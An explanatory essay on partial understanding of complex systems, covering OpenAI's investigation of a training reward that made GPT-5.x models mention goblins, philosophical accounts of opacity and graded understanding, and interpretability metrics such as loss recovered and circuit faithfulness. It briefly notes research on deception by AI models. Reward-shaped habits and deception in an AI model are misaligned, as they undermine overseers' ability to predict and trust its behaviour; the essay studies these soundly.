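# Partial understanding of complex technical systems: degrees of understanding and how to design for them

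## What does it mean to understand a machine only in part?

Someone who partially understands a technical system can answer some questions about how and why it behaves as it does, but not all of them. With full understanding, they could answer any question about its behaviour and show that nothing hidden makes the answer wrong. Most people who build or run large software, power grids or airliners understand them only partially. Philosophers of science, engineers and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have all written about partial understanding, the AI researchers with some urgency because they can now build systems they cannot explain.

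One such system, a new language model called GPT-5.1 in OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, began to mention goblins in its answers. In November 2025 a safety researcher at the company noticed a few of these mentions and asked colleagues to add the word to a check of verbal tics. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the model's launch, and "gremlin" by 52%, which did not look especially alarming. A few months later, with GPT-5.4, the creatures appeared much more often. Staff found that the mentions were concentrated in answers to users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for the chatbot. These answers made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin".

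The cause lay in training, where a rule scores the model's answers and the model shifts towards whatever scores well. The rule meant to encourage a nerdy style also favoured creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets that staff audited, it tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers to the same problem without them. This didn't explain why goblins also turned up for users who had never picked the Nerdy setting. OpenAI's best explanation is that the habit transferred from that setting to the model's other answers. Creature words grew by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions, and some of the models' outputs went back into later training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by the time staff had worked this out. It had the same habit, and OpenAI resorted to a written instruction to suppress it in Codex, the company's coding tool.

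The investigation was good, but it produced only a partial understanding. The investigators compared outputs, rewards and training data, and learned enough to remove the reward and filter the data. Their account doesn't explain what changed inside the model or provide a way to predict the next odd habit. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), treats this as the general condition of the field. Pachocki writes that AI is "grown more than designed", and that researchers can find small mechanisms inside it, much as neuroscientists do in a brain, but its overall behavior cannot be described in a way that people can fully understand.

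Cases like this involve two claims. The first is that understanding comes in degrees, so whoever traced the goblins to a reward understands the model better than someone who has only noticed them, although neither understands it fully. (Philosophers disagree about what exactly there is more of when someone understands better.) The second is practical: engineers can aim for more understanding, and can design systems that people can understand better, without ever expecting to understand them completely. The practical claim could be false even if understanding does come in degrees. Perhaps the parts that people manage to understand are seldom the parts that matter, or perhaps partial understanding makes people more confident than they should be.

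### Arbesman's field biologists

Samuel Arbesman, a computational biologist by training, argued for living with partial understanding in *Overcomplicated* (2016), some years before chatbots of this kind existed. His example of what has gone wrong is 8 July 2015, when United Airlines grounded its flights because of a computer fault, the New York Stock Exchange halted trading, and the website of *The Wall Street Journal* went down. Some people suspected an attack. According to *The Rise of the Kluges* (Alexander, 2016), a review of the book for that newspaper, Arbesman instead saw an early warning that the systems have grown too complex for anyone to handle.

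Technical systems become this complex through steps that are each sensible. Engineers add new features and layers to old ones, which Arbesman calls accretion. They connect the system to other systems. They also make it handle more and more "edge cases", rare events that barely affect ordinary performance but still need handling. For example, a payroll program has to pay an employee who moves abroad in the middle of a month. After enough years of this, the system is a "kluge", a cobbled-together mess that mostly works but is nearly impossible to simplify.

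In the RealClearBooks interview *Technology is Too Complicated*, Arbesman cites the computer scientist Danny Hillis, who says that each expert knows one piece of the puzzle and the whole picture is too big to comprehend. For this to be more than the ordinary division of labour needed to build a jet engine, failures must come from the interactions between the pieces, which are nobody's speciality. Alexander contrasts two cases. After the *Challenger* space shuttle exploded in 1986, a committee could identify the cause, a rubber seal that had stiffened in the cold. When Toyota cars accelerated out of control, outside experts in a lawsuit blamed, on Alexander's telling, the unpredictable interaction of pieces of software. The publisher's description of Arbesman's book lists the Toyota case among those whose answers "still elude us", so it is safer to treat it as evidence that the cause was hard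 to find than as a settled finding about what the cause was.

Arbesman recommends changing how people study the machines they have. He doesn't conclude that engineers should go back to simple machines, which is the advice the reviewer in IEEE Spectrum's *Cozying Up to Complexity* (2017) expected and was ready to argue with. Low (2016), in *Overcomplicated Technology and the Need for Biological Thinking*, reposted the passage that explains this change. "Physics thinking" is the search for a few laws that unify what we observe, as a handful of equations did for electricity and magnetism. It works well where the parts are identical and interact in uniform ways, like the particles of a gas. "Biological thinking" accommodates many different facts and uses modest models that cover only some of them. Living things have a huge number of different parts, and a part makes little sense away from the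 whole. To see what the nucleus of an amoeba does, for example, you need the rest of the amoeba. Living things also have a history of small changes that accumulated through tinkering. Arbesman thinks that large technical systems resemble organisms in both ways.

The model to follow is the field biologist, who studies how a handful of species interact, knows that they are a small part of the ecosystem, and keeps track of the assumptions made along the way. In the longer quotations in Farnam Street's *The Need for Biological Thinking to Solve Complex Problems*, Arbesman wants people to catalogue the details of technical systems in the same way, including their bugs and failures. Biologists also need to intervene in what they study. To get a useful strain of bacteria, they may irradiate a culture or expose it to toxic chemicals and see which mutants appear. Engineers can similarly run cautious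 experiments on a system and revise their picture of it after each one.

Arbesman keeps part of the physicist's approach. He calls the two ways of thinking "distinct, and often complementary", a milder position than that of the publisher's blurb, which has readers abandoning their need for governing principles altogether. Both, he writes, seek general and predictive theories. He also leaves out detail, as physicists do, provided one first picks the right resolution. For a computer network, that might be the signals in the circuits, the shape of a program, or the traffic of the whole network with the individual machines ignored. Alexander objects that the contrast is overdrawn. Linnaeus, a collector, tried to fit all living things into one system of classification, and Newton got his law of gravity by admitting that he did not know what caused gravity. Arbesman partly concedes the point when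 he calls Darwin a unifier. The contrast then amounts mostly to advice to collect and tinker first, and to unify where the facts allow it.

OpenAI's investigators worked in roughly this way. They counted words, sorted the counts by setting, noticed a cluster and then ran comparisons. But their ignorance differed from the kind Arbesman describes, because nobody wrote the goblins, whereas every line of a kluge had an author who could have explained it at the time.

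### Secrecy, skill and scale

Philosophers call this kind of ignorance opacity, the extent to which a person cannot know the steps that lead from a system's inputs to its outputs. Paul Humphreys developed the best-known version of the idea in his work on computer simulations in the 2000s. According to the summary in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026), a simulation is opaque because people, as finite reasoners, cannot know all the relevant steps by which it reaches a result. Which steps are relevant is less clear. On a narrow reading they are only the computer's own operations, while a broad reading also includes the modellers' choices, such as parameter values. On either reading, a process is opaque both to a person who misses one relevant step and to a person who misses nearly all of them. The definition therefore separates full understanding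 from partial understanding but does little to distinguish degrees of partial understanding.

Jenna Burrell's *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016) identifies three sources of opacity. The first is secrecy, when a company keeps its code or data to itself. The second is lack of skill, since published code doesn't help someone who cannot read it. The third is scale. A machine-learning system works with so many quantities at once, in ways so unlike human reasoning, that even an expert with access to every file cannot follow it. Disclosure deals with secrecy and teaching deals with lack of skill, but neither would have helped OpenAI's staff, who already had the files and the training.

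The phrase "black box" tends to obscure partial understanding. In *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain*, Henry (2026) describes hearing a physicist tell a university audience that AIs are black boxes because no one fully understands them. Henry agreed that no one does, but thought the slogan confused the claim that nobody can look inside with the claim that nobody has finished understanding what is there. The first claim is true for a customer who sends text to a company's server and gets text back, but false for anyone who has the model's files.

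Kathleen Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020) instead distinguishes three things a person might see into: the algorithm, its realisation in code, and a particular run of that code on a particular machine with particular data. Someone may see into one but not another. With the payroll program, an accountant may know the rule for overtime and a programmer may know which lines carry it out, while neither knows that a damaged file made last Friday's run skip forty people. Neural networks, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, are hard to fit into this scheme, because people can read the code that trains and runs them without finding in it what the networks have learned.

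### What is inside a neural network

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights, which are set by training rather than written by a programmer. It is made up of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a simple function. The output is the neuron's activation for that input. Suppose that a neuron receives 3 and 1, its weights are 0.5 and −1, and its function leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The sum is 1.5 − 1, so the activation is 0.5. If the second input rises from 1 to 2, the sum falls to −0.5 and the activation is zero. Neurons are arranged in layers, with each layer feeding the next, and the last layer produces the network's answer.

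Training starts from weights drawn at random. The network makes a prediction, and a formula called the loss measures how far off it is. For each weight, the training program then works out the slope of the loss, meaning how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up a little, and moves the weight the other way:

new weight = old weight − (learning rate × slope)

If a weight is 0.5, the slope is 2 and the learning rate is 0.01, the new weight is 0.48. Each step like this is easy to understand, and the program keeps repeating it for all the weights on fresh examples.

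Anyone with the file of finished weights can calculate exactly what the network will output for any input. But no weight is labelled "goblin", so they can't simply read from the file why goblins appear when the tone is playful, or what would happen to the other answers if someone removed them. Biologists have a similar problem. They have had the complete wiring diagram of a small worm, with 302 neurons, since the 1980s, and as Henry points out, they still argue about what it does and why.

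In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue that complexity does not make a network unexplainable. On their view, an explanation that derives an output from laws and observed facts is still an explanation when someone replaces one law with a hundred smaller ones that together entail it. It is only harder to follow. Complexity takes away understanding, and what they call interpretation restores some of it by turning one explanation into another that people can grasp better. Interpretation may be total or partial. A doctor who wants to know why a network flagged a scan may feel that "explainable" means little if a derivation with a billion steps qualifies. Still, their view identifies the problem correctly, because the full calculation is available and people lack a version of it that they can use.

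Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to produce such versions by explaining a network's behaviour through its internal parts and their interactions. Single neurons are poor parts to use, since one neuron is often active for several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second model, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the network's activations using a very long list of items called features. "Sparse" means that only a few features are active at a time. A person who reads the texts that activate a feature can sometimes see what they have in common. A circuit is a small set of connected neurons or features that is thought to produce one behaviour. In the case of the goblins, there might be a feature that is active for mythical creatures and a circuit that links it to a playful tone. Such a circuit would explain how the habit works, but the reward OpenAI reported would still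 be needed to explain how the model acquired it.

### Why the training is hard to follow too

Most work on opacity concerns the finished network. Stein and Raidl study the training that produces it, and ask why training should be puzzling when engineers have the data, the code and every intermediate weight. They argue that training behaves like complex systems in nature in three respects.

Neural network training is sensitive to its starting point. The textbook illustration of such sensitivity is a formula from population biology, in which next year's population is 4 × x × (1 − x), with x this year's population as a share of the maximum. A starting value of 0.51 gives about 0.53 after ten rounds, while 0.52 gives about 0.996. In networks, the rule for drawing the first random weights is what matters. Stein and Raidl cite an experiment in which a network learned its task under one such rule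 but failed to learn it at all under another rule that differed in a single parameter.

Training also involves feedback. The slope for each weight depends on all the other weights, so each adjustment affects the next, and no one has found a manageable theory that tracks the individual weights of a realistic network. Training depends on its context too, meaning the data and their order. In one cited experiment, changing a single training image by an amount too small to see flipped the network's classification of 16 of 30 test images.

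An AI engineer faced with such sensitivity can't blame imperfect measurements, as a meteorologist can, because the training program describes the process exactly. The engineer lacks what Stein and Raidl call pragmatic understanding, the ability to foresee the general character of a result without running the calculation, and to steer it. Engineers often choose the starting rule by guesswork.

They conclude that some of this opacity may be irreducible, since a network without these properties would no longer learn in the same way. Their further claim that it is not a matter of cognitive limitation is harder to accept. If opacity is the failure to foresee what a calculation will yield, it surely depends on who is trying to foresee it, as Humphreys's discussion of finite reasoners suggests. The experiments they rely on were also done mostly on image classifiers of the 2010s, and it is uncertain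 how far the findings apply to large language models.

Even if they are right that something will always remain unexplained, we could still learn more. Stein and Raidl's example of feedback is a pair of equations for predators and prey. The equations cannot predict whether a particular fox will catch a particular hare, but they describe how the two populations rise and fall together. They suggest that finding the level of detail at which a network can be described in this way is a promising route. This is close to what Arbesman meant by choosing the right resolution.

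## Does understanding come in degrees?

A biologist who has the equations for predators and prey understands foxes and hares to some extent, and one who also knows where the hares hide in winter understands them better. We don't usually talk about knowing a single fact in degrees. People either know that the Earth orbits the Sun or they don't, however strong or weak their evidence, but their understanding of why it does can be better or worse. Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, gives the example of a child who says that the Sun's gravity keeps the Earth going round. A teacher may accept this as understanding, but the same answer would not be enough in an undergraduate seminar, and the undergraduates' answers might not satisfy a panel of astrophysicists.

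Philosophers distinguish understanding why something is so from objectual understanding, which is understanding a whole subject, such as climate change or the First World War. A complex machine counts as a subject because people have many questions about it. *Explicating Objectual Understanding* (Baumberger, 2019) discusses two ideas that make it seem natural for this understanding to come in degrees. Jonathan Kvanvig links understanding to a person's ability to connect one belief with others, and such connections can be few or many. Catherine Elgin points out that scientists often understand things through idealised models, which are false in some respects. Knowledge is usually defined as requiring truth, so a roughly right model falls short of it. The model can still give understanding, and presumably gives more as it improves.

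### Where the scale starts and ends

If understanding comes in degrees, we need to specify what varies. One approach defines the minimum that counts as understanding and then describes how it can improve. Stephen Grimm starts with a reliable grasp of what depends on what, which even young children and higher animals can have. This improves into "reflective" understanding when the person can also put the dependencies into words. Baumberger objects that putting things into words is a new ability, so it is unclear why the result is better understanding rather than understanding plus something else.

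Kareem Khalifa and Christoph Kelp instead measure understanding by how close a person's knowledge comes to a maximum. For Khalifa, the maximum is knowing the best explanation of a thing, while for Kelp it is knowing everything there is to know about the thing, with all of it properly connected. Without the connections, someone could know every fact about a chemical test and still understand little, for example if they learned each fact from a different informant, each speaking a different language, and never put the facts together.

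Kelp also argues that Khalifa has picked the wrong maximum. Suppose a garage gives a driver the correct and complete explanation for her car's surging, a faulty speed sensor. Another garage then blames a sticking throttle, and she can't tell who is right until a test rules the throttle out. She now understands the surging better than she did at the start, although she knows the same explanation. Khalifa can reply that she didn't really know the explanation while she was unable to rule out a rival. That seems too strict, since people know many things on someone's word without being able to rule out rival explanations. Still, Kelp doesn't say how to calculate the distance from his own maximum, and philosophers disagree about what the maximum should include. Malfatti (2022), for example, requires truth and intelligibility, among other things, but not novel predictions.

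Baumberger's own account doesn't fix either end of the scale. A person understands a subject through a theory only if they accept the theory firmly enough to use it. How well they understand the subject depends on how well they can use the theory, how closely it fits the facts, and how good their reasons are for accepting it. Accepting it more firmly doesn't improve their understanding. Baumberger uses "theory" broadly enough to include a history book or a diagram.

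Alison Hills lists six abilities needed to use an explanation, and Beisbart reproduces the list in *Digging deeper with deep learning?* Suppose the question is why a car's cruise control, which holds a set speed, lets the car slow down a little at the foot of a hill. The explanation is that the system opens the throttle further only after it has measured a drop in speed. Someone who understands this can follow the explanation when another person gives it, and can put it in their own words. They can conclude from how the system works that the car will slow, and when they notice the slowing, they can name its cause. They can also do both for similar cases, predicting that the car will briefly run too fast as it goes over the top of the hill and explaining why a friend's car slows when it meets a headwind. Beisbart notes that understanding comes in degrees on this view because people have these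 abilities to different extents.

### Three people and one cruise control

These accounts suggest at least five ways one person can understand a machine better than another. That person may know about more aspects of it (breadth), know more about why each thing happens (depth), make fewer mistakes (accuracy), see better how the parts fit together (connection), or be able to answer more questions about what would happen if something were different.

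Suppose three people know the same cruise control. The driver has used it for ten years. He knows every button, knows that touching the brake switches the system off, and expects the dip in speed at the foot of a hill. To him these are separate rules of thumb, and he wrongly believes that the system will hold the car back on a steep descent. The mechanic drives the same model and repairs it. She knows everything the driver knows and doesn't share his mistake. She also knows the sensor that measures speed, the small motor that opens the throttle and the switch behind the brake pedal, and she can say what would happen if the sensor failed.

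The engineer has never sat in this car, but he knows the rule by which systems of this type set the throttle. A simplified version is:

throttle (%) = 20 + 5 × gap + boost

The gap is how many km/h too slow the car is. The boost starts at zero, grows while the car is too slow, and shrinks while it is too fast. Suppose the car needs 20% to hold 100 km/h on a flat road and 35% on a certain hill. Without the boost, the car would settle at 97 km/h on the hill, because a gap of 3 supplies the missing 15 points. The boost keeps growing until it supplies all 15 points by itself, which brings the car back to 100. The engineer can therefore work out what a heavy trailer would do without trying it. But he can't say what the buttons do or what switches the system off, and he doesn't know that the maker of this car has limited the boost.

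Rough scores from 0 to 3 might look like this:

| | Driver | Mechanic | Engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Depth | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Accuracy | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Connection | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| "What if" questions | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The mechanic understands the cruise control better than the driver, since she scores higher in every row. The engineer scores higher than both in depth, connection and "what if" questions, but lower than both in breadth. Whether the mechanic or the engineer ranks higher overall depends on how the scores are weighted. They tie at 12 points each with equal weights, but she leads by 15 to 13 if breadth counts double, and he leads by 15 to 14 if depth counts double.

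Mathematicians call this a partial order, meaning that some pairs can be ranked and others cannot. The word "spectrum" is therefore misleading, because it suggests that everybody has a place on a single line. When each of two people is ahead on one criterion, Baumberger thinks that people can weigh the criteria by intuitive judgement in a given context, but that an exact rule for every context is usually impossible. Scientists projecting regional climate will accept a model that is harder to use if it is closer to the facts, while teachers will often prefer a less accurate model that is easier to use. Similarly, a garage would rather hire the mechanic, and a design office would rather hire the engineer.

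The two are hard to compare partly because they know different kinds of thing. The vision scientist David Marr proposed three levels for studying a system that processes information. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) explains them with a cash register. The computational level concerns what the machine does, which is addition. The algorithmic level concerns how it represents numbers and the steps it follows. To add 89 and 12 in decimal, it can add 9 and 2, write 1, carry 1 to the tens and continue from there. In binary the same sum is 1011001 + 1100 = 1100101, with different digits to carry. The implementation level concerns the physical parts that carry out the steps, whether cogs or silicon chips.

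A person can understand a system well at one level and not at all at another. A cashier knows what the register does without knowing the steps or the parts, and a technician could trace every wire without noticing that the machine adds. With the cruise control, the driver knows what the system does, the engineer knows the procedure, and the mechanic knows the hardware and what it is for. He and colleagues stress that the levels constrain one another. If the mechanic finds no map and no camera, the system can't be following a procedure that uses information about hills ahead, but she still has to find out which of the remaining procedures it follows. AI research can also address some levels more than others. He and colleagues looked at work on deception by AI models and judged that most of it addressed the implementation level and some of it the algorithms. The computational question of what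 function deception has in a model's overall behaviour had received relatively little attention.

### Yes-or-no answers on a graded scale

Even if understanding comes in degrees, people still say that someone understands a thing or doesn't. Philosophers who accept degrees often explain this by a threshold that varies with context, just as a person must be taller to count as "tall" among basketball players than among jockeys. In Kelp's version, the context sets a task, and a person counts as understanding if they know enough to perform it, assuming they have the other skills it requires.

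Wei has built a formal logic around graded understanding. For each question there is a series of standards, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, each more demanding than the last. Explanations have grades, and a person meets standard 3, say, if they have a single explanation of grade 3 or higher that is available in every situation they regard as possible. They must also know the fact they are explaining. Wei can then define two further ideas:

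- A person's degree of understanding is the highest standard they meet, or 0 if they meet none.
- Ann understands why something is so better than Bob does if her degree is higher than his and Bob at least knows that it is so.

Suppose that a child understands why the Earth orbits the Sun to degree 1, an undergraduate to degree 2 and an astrophysicist to degree 4. In a context where the standard is 1, all three understand why. In a context where the standard is 2, the child doesn't, although nothing about the child has changed. In both contexts, the astrophysicist understands better than the undergraduate, and the undergraduate better than the child. Someone who knows only that the Earth orbits the Sun has degree 0, so the child understands better than they do. Ideal understanding would mean meeting every standard in an endless series.

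Vague explanations also get lower grades. Someone may think that either lightning or arson caused a forest fire, and be able to explain the fire either way. Their combined explanation, "lightning or arson", doesn't tell them which it was. Wei grades such a combination lower than either of its parts, so two explanations of grade 3 combine into one of grade 2 at most.

In this logic, any two people who know a fact are either tied or ranked. The pairs that nobody could rank seem to have disappeared because Wei assumes that someone has already ordered the standards. A more demanding standard might require an explanation that is more specific, better integrated, or more robust when circumstances change, and the choice between these lies outside the logic. Wei also compares people on only one question at a time. The engineer understands better why the car slows at the foot of a hill, and the mechanic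 understands better why the cruise control cut out when the car hit a pothole (a loose brake switch). Understanding a cruise control involves both questions and many more, so ranking people by how well they understand the whole machine again gives only a partial order.

A threshold for understanding a whole machine is therefore not simply a point on a line. Baumberger allows for a separate minimum on each criterion, or for a combined one that lets strength in one place make up for weakness in another. With a minimum of 2 in every row of the table, the mechanic passes and the engineer fails. With a minimum total of 12, both pass. (How high to set the bar before relying on a machine also depends on what could go wrong.)

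### Sudden insights, false theories and oracles

Understanding can come in degrees even when an insight arrives all at once, because a sudden change can still be a change from less to more. The driver may wonder about the dip in speed for years and then see in a moment that the system can only react to speed it has already lost, but he still can't explain how the boost closes the gap. The feeling of insight is also a poor guide to understanding. Beisbart cites the philosopher J. D. Trout's warning that people have had this feeling about "explanations" that explain very little by current standards. Sudden insight has some force as an objection to degrees for small questions that depend on one idea, where there may be only a single step to take.

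A person may have a detailed theory that they use with ease but that is wrong, and it sounds odd to say that they understand the subject a little. On Baumberger's account, someone who accepts a theory and does at all well on just one of his three criteria has minimal understanding, though he doubts that people would call it understanding without qualification in any context. Beisbart excludes explanations that are false in every respect, which seems the better rule. Understanding then requires some accuracy, however well a person does on the other criteria, and greater accuracy still increases the degree of understanding.

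Most false theories are right about something, however. In the sixteenth century, Ptolemy's theory, which put the Earth at the centre, was easier to use than Copernicus's and predicted the planets' motion better. Henk de Regt and Victor Gijsbers are willing to conclude that an astronomer who followed Ptolemy understood that motion better than a follower of Copernicus did. Baumberger imagines a time when the two theories were equally easy to use and equally good at predicting, and thinks the Copernican would then clearly have the better understanding. This is a good argument that accuracy matters, but it doesn't show who understood the planets better in the actual sixteenth century, and perhaps neither did.

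According to de Regt and Dennis Dieks, an oracle that always predicted correctly but never gave a reason would not be a scientific theory, because scientists also want to grasp how the predictions come about. Their test for understanding is whether someone can foresee roughly what follows from a theory without doing the exact calculation, which is close to Stein and Raidl's pragmatic understanding. The engineer passes this test when he says that a trailer will make the dip deeper.

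Chirimuuta (2018), in *Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience*, applies this test to models of the brain. For nearly three decades, researchers who wanted to move a cursor or a robotic arm with signals from the motor cortex relied on a very simple model. It assumes that each neuron fires most when the person intends to move in its preferred direction, with firing falling off along a cosine curve as the intended direction turns away, and that the preferred directions are spread evenly. Researchers now believe both assumptions are false, yet the model worked surprisingly well, partly because the brain compensates for the errors during use. Neural networks predict the activity of neurons far more accurately, but Chirimuuta argues that scientists learn less from them about how the brain works. On this view, predictive accuracy trades off against understanding,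 and a model can give understanding without being literally true.

If the two can occur separately like this, perhaps prediction by itself is not a degree of understanding. Gijsbers gives an intermediate case, in which eighteenth-century biologists who classified animals by their anatomy could correctly predict features that they could not explain. Khalifa replies to cases of this sort that a correct explanation would give greater understanding. That may well be true, but it leaves room for a lower degree of understanding without an explanation. These biologists seem to have had some understanding, because they knew the pattern themselves and could apply it to the next animal, which someone who only reads out an oracle's answers can't do.

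### What people can learn from an opaque model

An oracle that scientists can test might still teach them something. Sullivan (2022) argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that a model's opacity need not limit how much people learn about the world from it. One of her examples is Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation. Two types of coin sit on a board, and a coin moves to the nearest empty square if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other type. This repeats until no coin moves. The board ends up segregated, even though a coin stays put when only 30% of its neighbours are of its own type.

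People can learn from this model without knowing which programming language a computer version uses, or even whether there is a computer. In 1971, however, they lacked evidence that preferences about neighbours affect where real people move, and some limited evidence came about twenty years later. Sullivan calls this kind of gap "link uncertainty" and thinks it is also the main obstacle with neural networks such as Deep Patient, which predicts schizophrenia, severe diabetes and other illnesses from medical records more accurately than competing models.

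Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart replied that the comparison fails. Anyone can state Schelling's rule in a sentence or two, but there is no comparably short statement of the rule learned by a network that recognises handwritten digits. No one could list all the network's answers either, since there are about 10^236 possible black-and-white images of just 28 by 28 pixels. And if people don't know which features a network relies on, it may be predicting well for the wrong reasons. Räz and Beisbart mention a model for deciding which patients to admit to hospital that was largely accurate but made harmful mistakes in some cases.

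A defender of Sullivan could answer that a network which relies on the wrong features just has a poor link to the world. Räz and Beisbart accept that the two problems are connected, and take this as a reason to doubt that anyone can remove the uncertainty about the link while the network remains opaque.

Räz and Beisbart also object that appealing to degrees can make the dispute trivial. If a hint about where to look next is enough for some understanding, then Sullivan is right, but hardly anyone would have disagreed. If the dispute is about maximal understanding, her critics are right just as trivially, because any gap in what people know about the network might keep them from the maximum. To have a real disagreement, the two sides need to name a degree that is demanding but achievable. Räz and Beisbart choose something close to a correct explanation of why the phenomenon occurs, and by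 that standard they think our ignorance about neural networks does limit our understanding.

Beisbart's later paper partly reconciles the two sides. He describes a set of 32 networks that forecast four weather variables across the globe only slightly less accurately than a leading weather model, although their makers built in almost no meteorology. (More recent networks have outperformed the traditional models.) Beisbart argues that a scientist can understand from such a network why a storm occurred only if the network contains an explanation of the storm and the scientist has good reason to accept that explanation and can use it. Scientists usually don't know whether a network contains an explanation, but they can still use the network to collect clues in a longer investigation. He thinks this is what the more optimistic authors had in mind.

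The network may even understand more than its users do. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) proposes a graded account of understanding that applies to machines as well as people. On this account, a system that merely memorises its data has no understanding, while one whose compact internal model predicts well in many conditions has a good deal. Freeborn thinks that current networks often have some understanding, but that it is split into many fragments that work locally, with few principles to connect them. By this measure, a network could understand the weather fairly well without its forecasts helping the people who read them understand either the weather or the network any better.

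## How can progress in understanding a neural network be measured?

Someone who claims to understand a neural network can check the claim against the network itself. They can run it on any input, switch off any part, and see whether they expected the result. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, suggest testing explanations on volunteers, who predict what a network will do on new inputs:

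usefulness = (share predicted correctly with the explanation) − (share predicted correctly without it)

If volunteers are right 60% of the time without the explanation and 75% of the time with it, the explanation improves their accuracy by 15 percentage points. This test is close to what Hills and de Regt mean by understanding, because it checks whether people can use an explanation. But such studies are slow and expensive, and an explanation that helps interpretability researchers may not help, say, doctors. Researchers more often test the explanation by computation, without volunteers. Those scores measure the quality of the explanation, but a person still has to understand it.

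### Putting the explanation in the network's place

If an explanation of one part of a network is right, a researcher should be able to take that part out, put the explanation in, and see the network work as before. A sparse autoencoder makes this easy to try, because it can also rebuild a layer's activations from their features. The researcher feeds the rebuilt activations to the later layers and measures the loss. For comparison, they also measure the loss of the intact network and the loss after ablating the layer, that is, replacing its activations with something uninformative:

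loss recovered = (loss when ablated − loss with explanation) / (loss when ablated − loss of the intact network)

Suppose the loss is 5.0 after ablation, 3.2 with the explanation and 3.0 for the intact network. The score is (5.0 − 3.2) / (5.0 − 3.0) = 1.8 / 2.0 = 0.9. An explanation no better than ablation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

The score depends on how the researcher ablates the layer. Barez and colleagues list three common methods, which replace the activations with zeros, with their averages, or with random noise of a similar size. If averages do less damage than zeros and give an ablated loss of 3.6, the same explanation scores 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.67. If noise does more damage and gives 11.0, it scores 7.8 / 8.0 = 0.975. An explanation that scores 0.9 at one laboratory may therefore be worse than one that scores 0.8 at another, if the two laboratories ablate differently.

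Even with a fixed method of ablation, the missing tenth is hard to interpret. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and found designs that improved scores of this kind. In hindsight the team thought it had learned little from the improvement. A perfect score would have been valuable but was never realistic, and nobody knew how small the remaining error had to be or what a sparse autoencoder with a given error was good for.

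A small increase in average loss can hide a complete failure on some words. In a language model, the loss is usually the average, over many words, of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. A loss of 3.0 corresponds to a typical probability of 5.0%, and a loss of 3.2 to 4.1%, which sounds like a small difference. But the extra 0.2 could come from an increase of 0.2 on every word, or from an increase of 10 on one word in fifty and none on the rest. An increase of 10 means that the probability of the right word has fallen by a factor of about 22,000, so the explanation has failed completely on those words, which may be the ones the researcher cares about. For example, an explanation of ChatGPT's model could leave out everything to do with goblins and hardly change the average loss.

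A smaller, less capable network might also have a loss of 3.2. In that case, the missing tenth could include everything the larger network can do that the smaller one can't.

Some researchers compare the rebuilt activations with the originals instead of measuring the loss. They divide the average squared error by the average squared distance of the original activations from their mean, which gives the share of the variation that the explanation leaves out. This avoids having to choose an ablation method, but it gives more weight to a large activation that later layers ignore than to a small one that they use.

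### Testing a circuit

A researcher who explains a behaviour by a circuit implies that the rest of the network doesn't matter for it. The circuit that became the standard example was described in 2022 by Kevin Wang and colleagues, who found it in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. It completes sentences like "When Anna and Paul came home, Paul gave the keys to" with the correct name, "Anna". The model has to detect which name occurs twice and produce the other one. It does so largely with attention heads, components that copy information from one word's position to another's. According to *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay by a researcher on OpenAI's interpretability team, the circuit contains more than two dozen whole attention heads, each with 64 channels, and leaves the layers of ordinary neurons unexplained.

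Researchers want a circuit to be faithful, meaning that it does the job about as well by itself as the whole network does. They also want it to be complete, with nothing important left out, and minimal, with nothing superfluous. A circuit can be faithful without being complete. Suppose a network scores 4 points on the name task, where the score measures how strongly it favours the right name. One part, the finder, detects the repeated name. Two other parts, the copiers, can each carry the other name into the answer, and either is enough. A circuit made of the finder and one copier would also score about 4, so it would be faithful, but it would be incomplete because it leaves out the second copier.

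The finder and the first copier score 4 by themselves, so they form a perfectly faithful circuit. The finder and the second copier do too, so one behaviour has two different circuits. This test gives a researcher who has found the first circuit no reason to suspect that the second exists.

To discover the omission, the researcher has to damage the circuit and the whole network in the same way. With the first copier off, the whole network still scores 4, because the second copier does the work, while the circuit of finder and first copier falls to 0. Write F for the score, M for the whole network, C for the circuit, and K for any set of parts taken from the circuit. Then:

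- C is faithful if F(C) is close to F(M).
- C is complete if F(C without K) is close to F(M without K) for every choice of K.
- C is minimal if, for each part in it, there is some K such that removing the part as well as K clearly changes the score.

The third condition includes K to account for backups like the second copier. Removing the second copier makes no difference while the first one works. Once the first is gone, removing the second takes the score from 4 to 0, so it belongs in the circuit. These definitions are hard to check fully because a circuit with 25 parts has more than 33 million sets K, and researchers can try only some of them.

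Simpler scores are less work but miss more. Barez and colleagues define sufficiency as the score with only the circuit on, divided by the intact network's score. For necessity, they divide the score with only the circuit off by the intact score, then subtract the result from 1. The finder and first copier get a perfect sufficiency of 4/4 = 1 and a perfect necessity of 1 − 0/4 = 1, even though the second copier is missing. Barez and colleagues also recommend comparing a circuit with random sets of parts of the same size, and checking that switching it off doesn't disturb unrelated behaviours. Neither check would reveal the second copier. The problem also occurs in real networks, and a critic who replied to *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* names such "self-repair" as one reason explanations are hard to make robust in practice.

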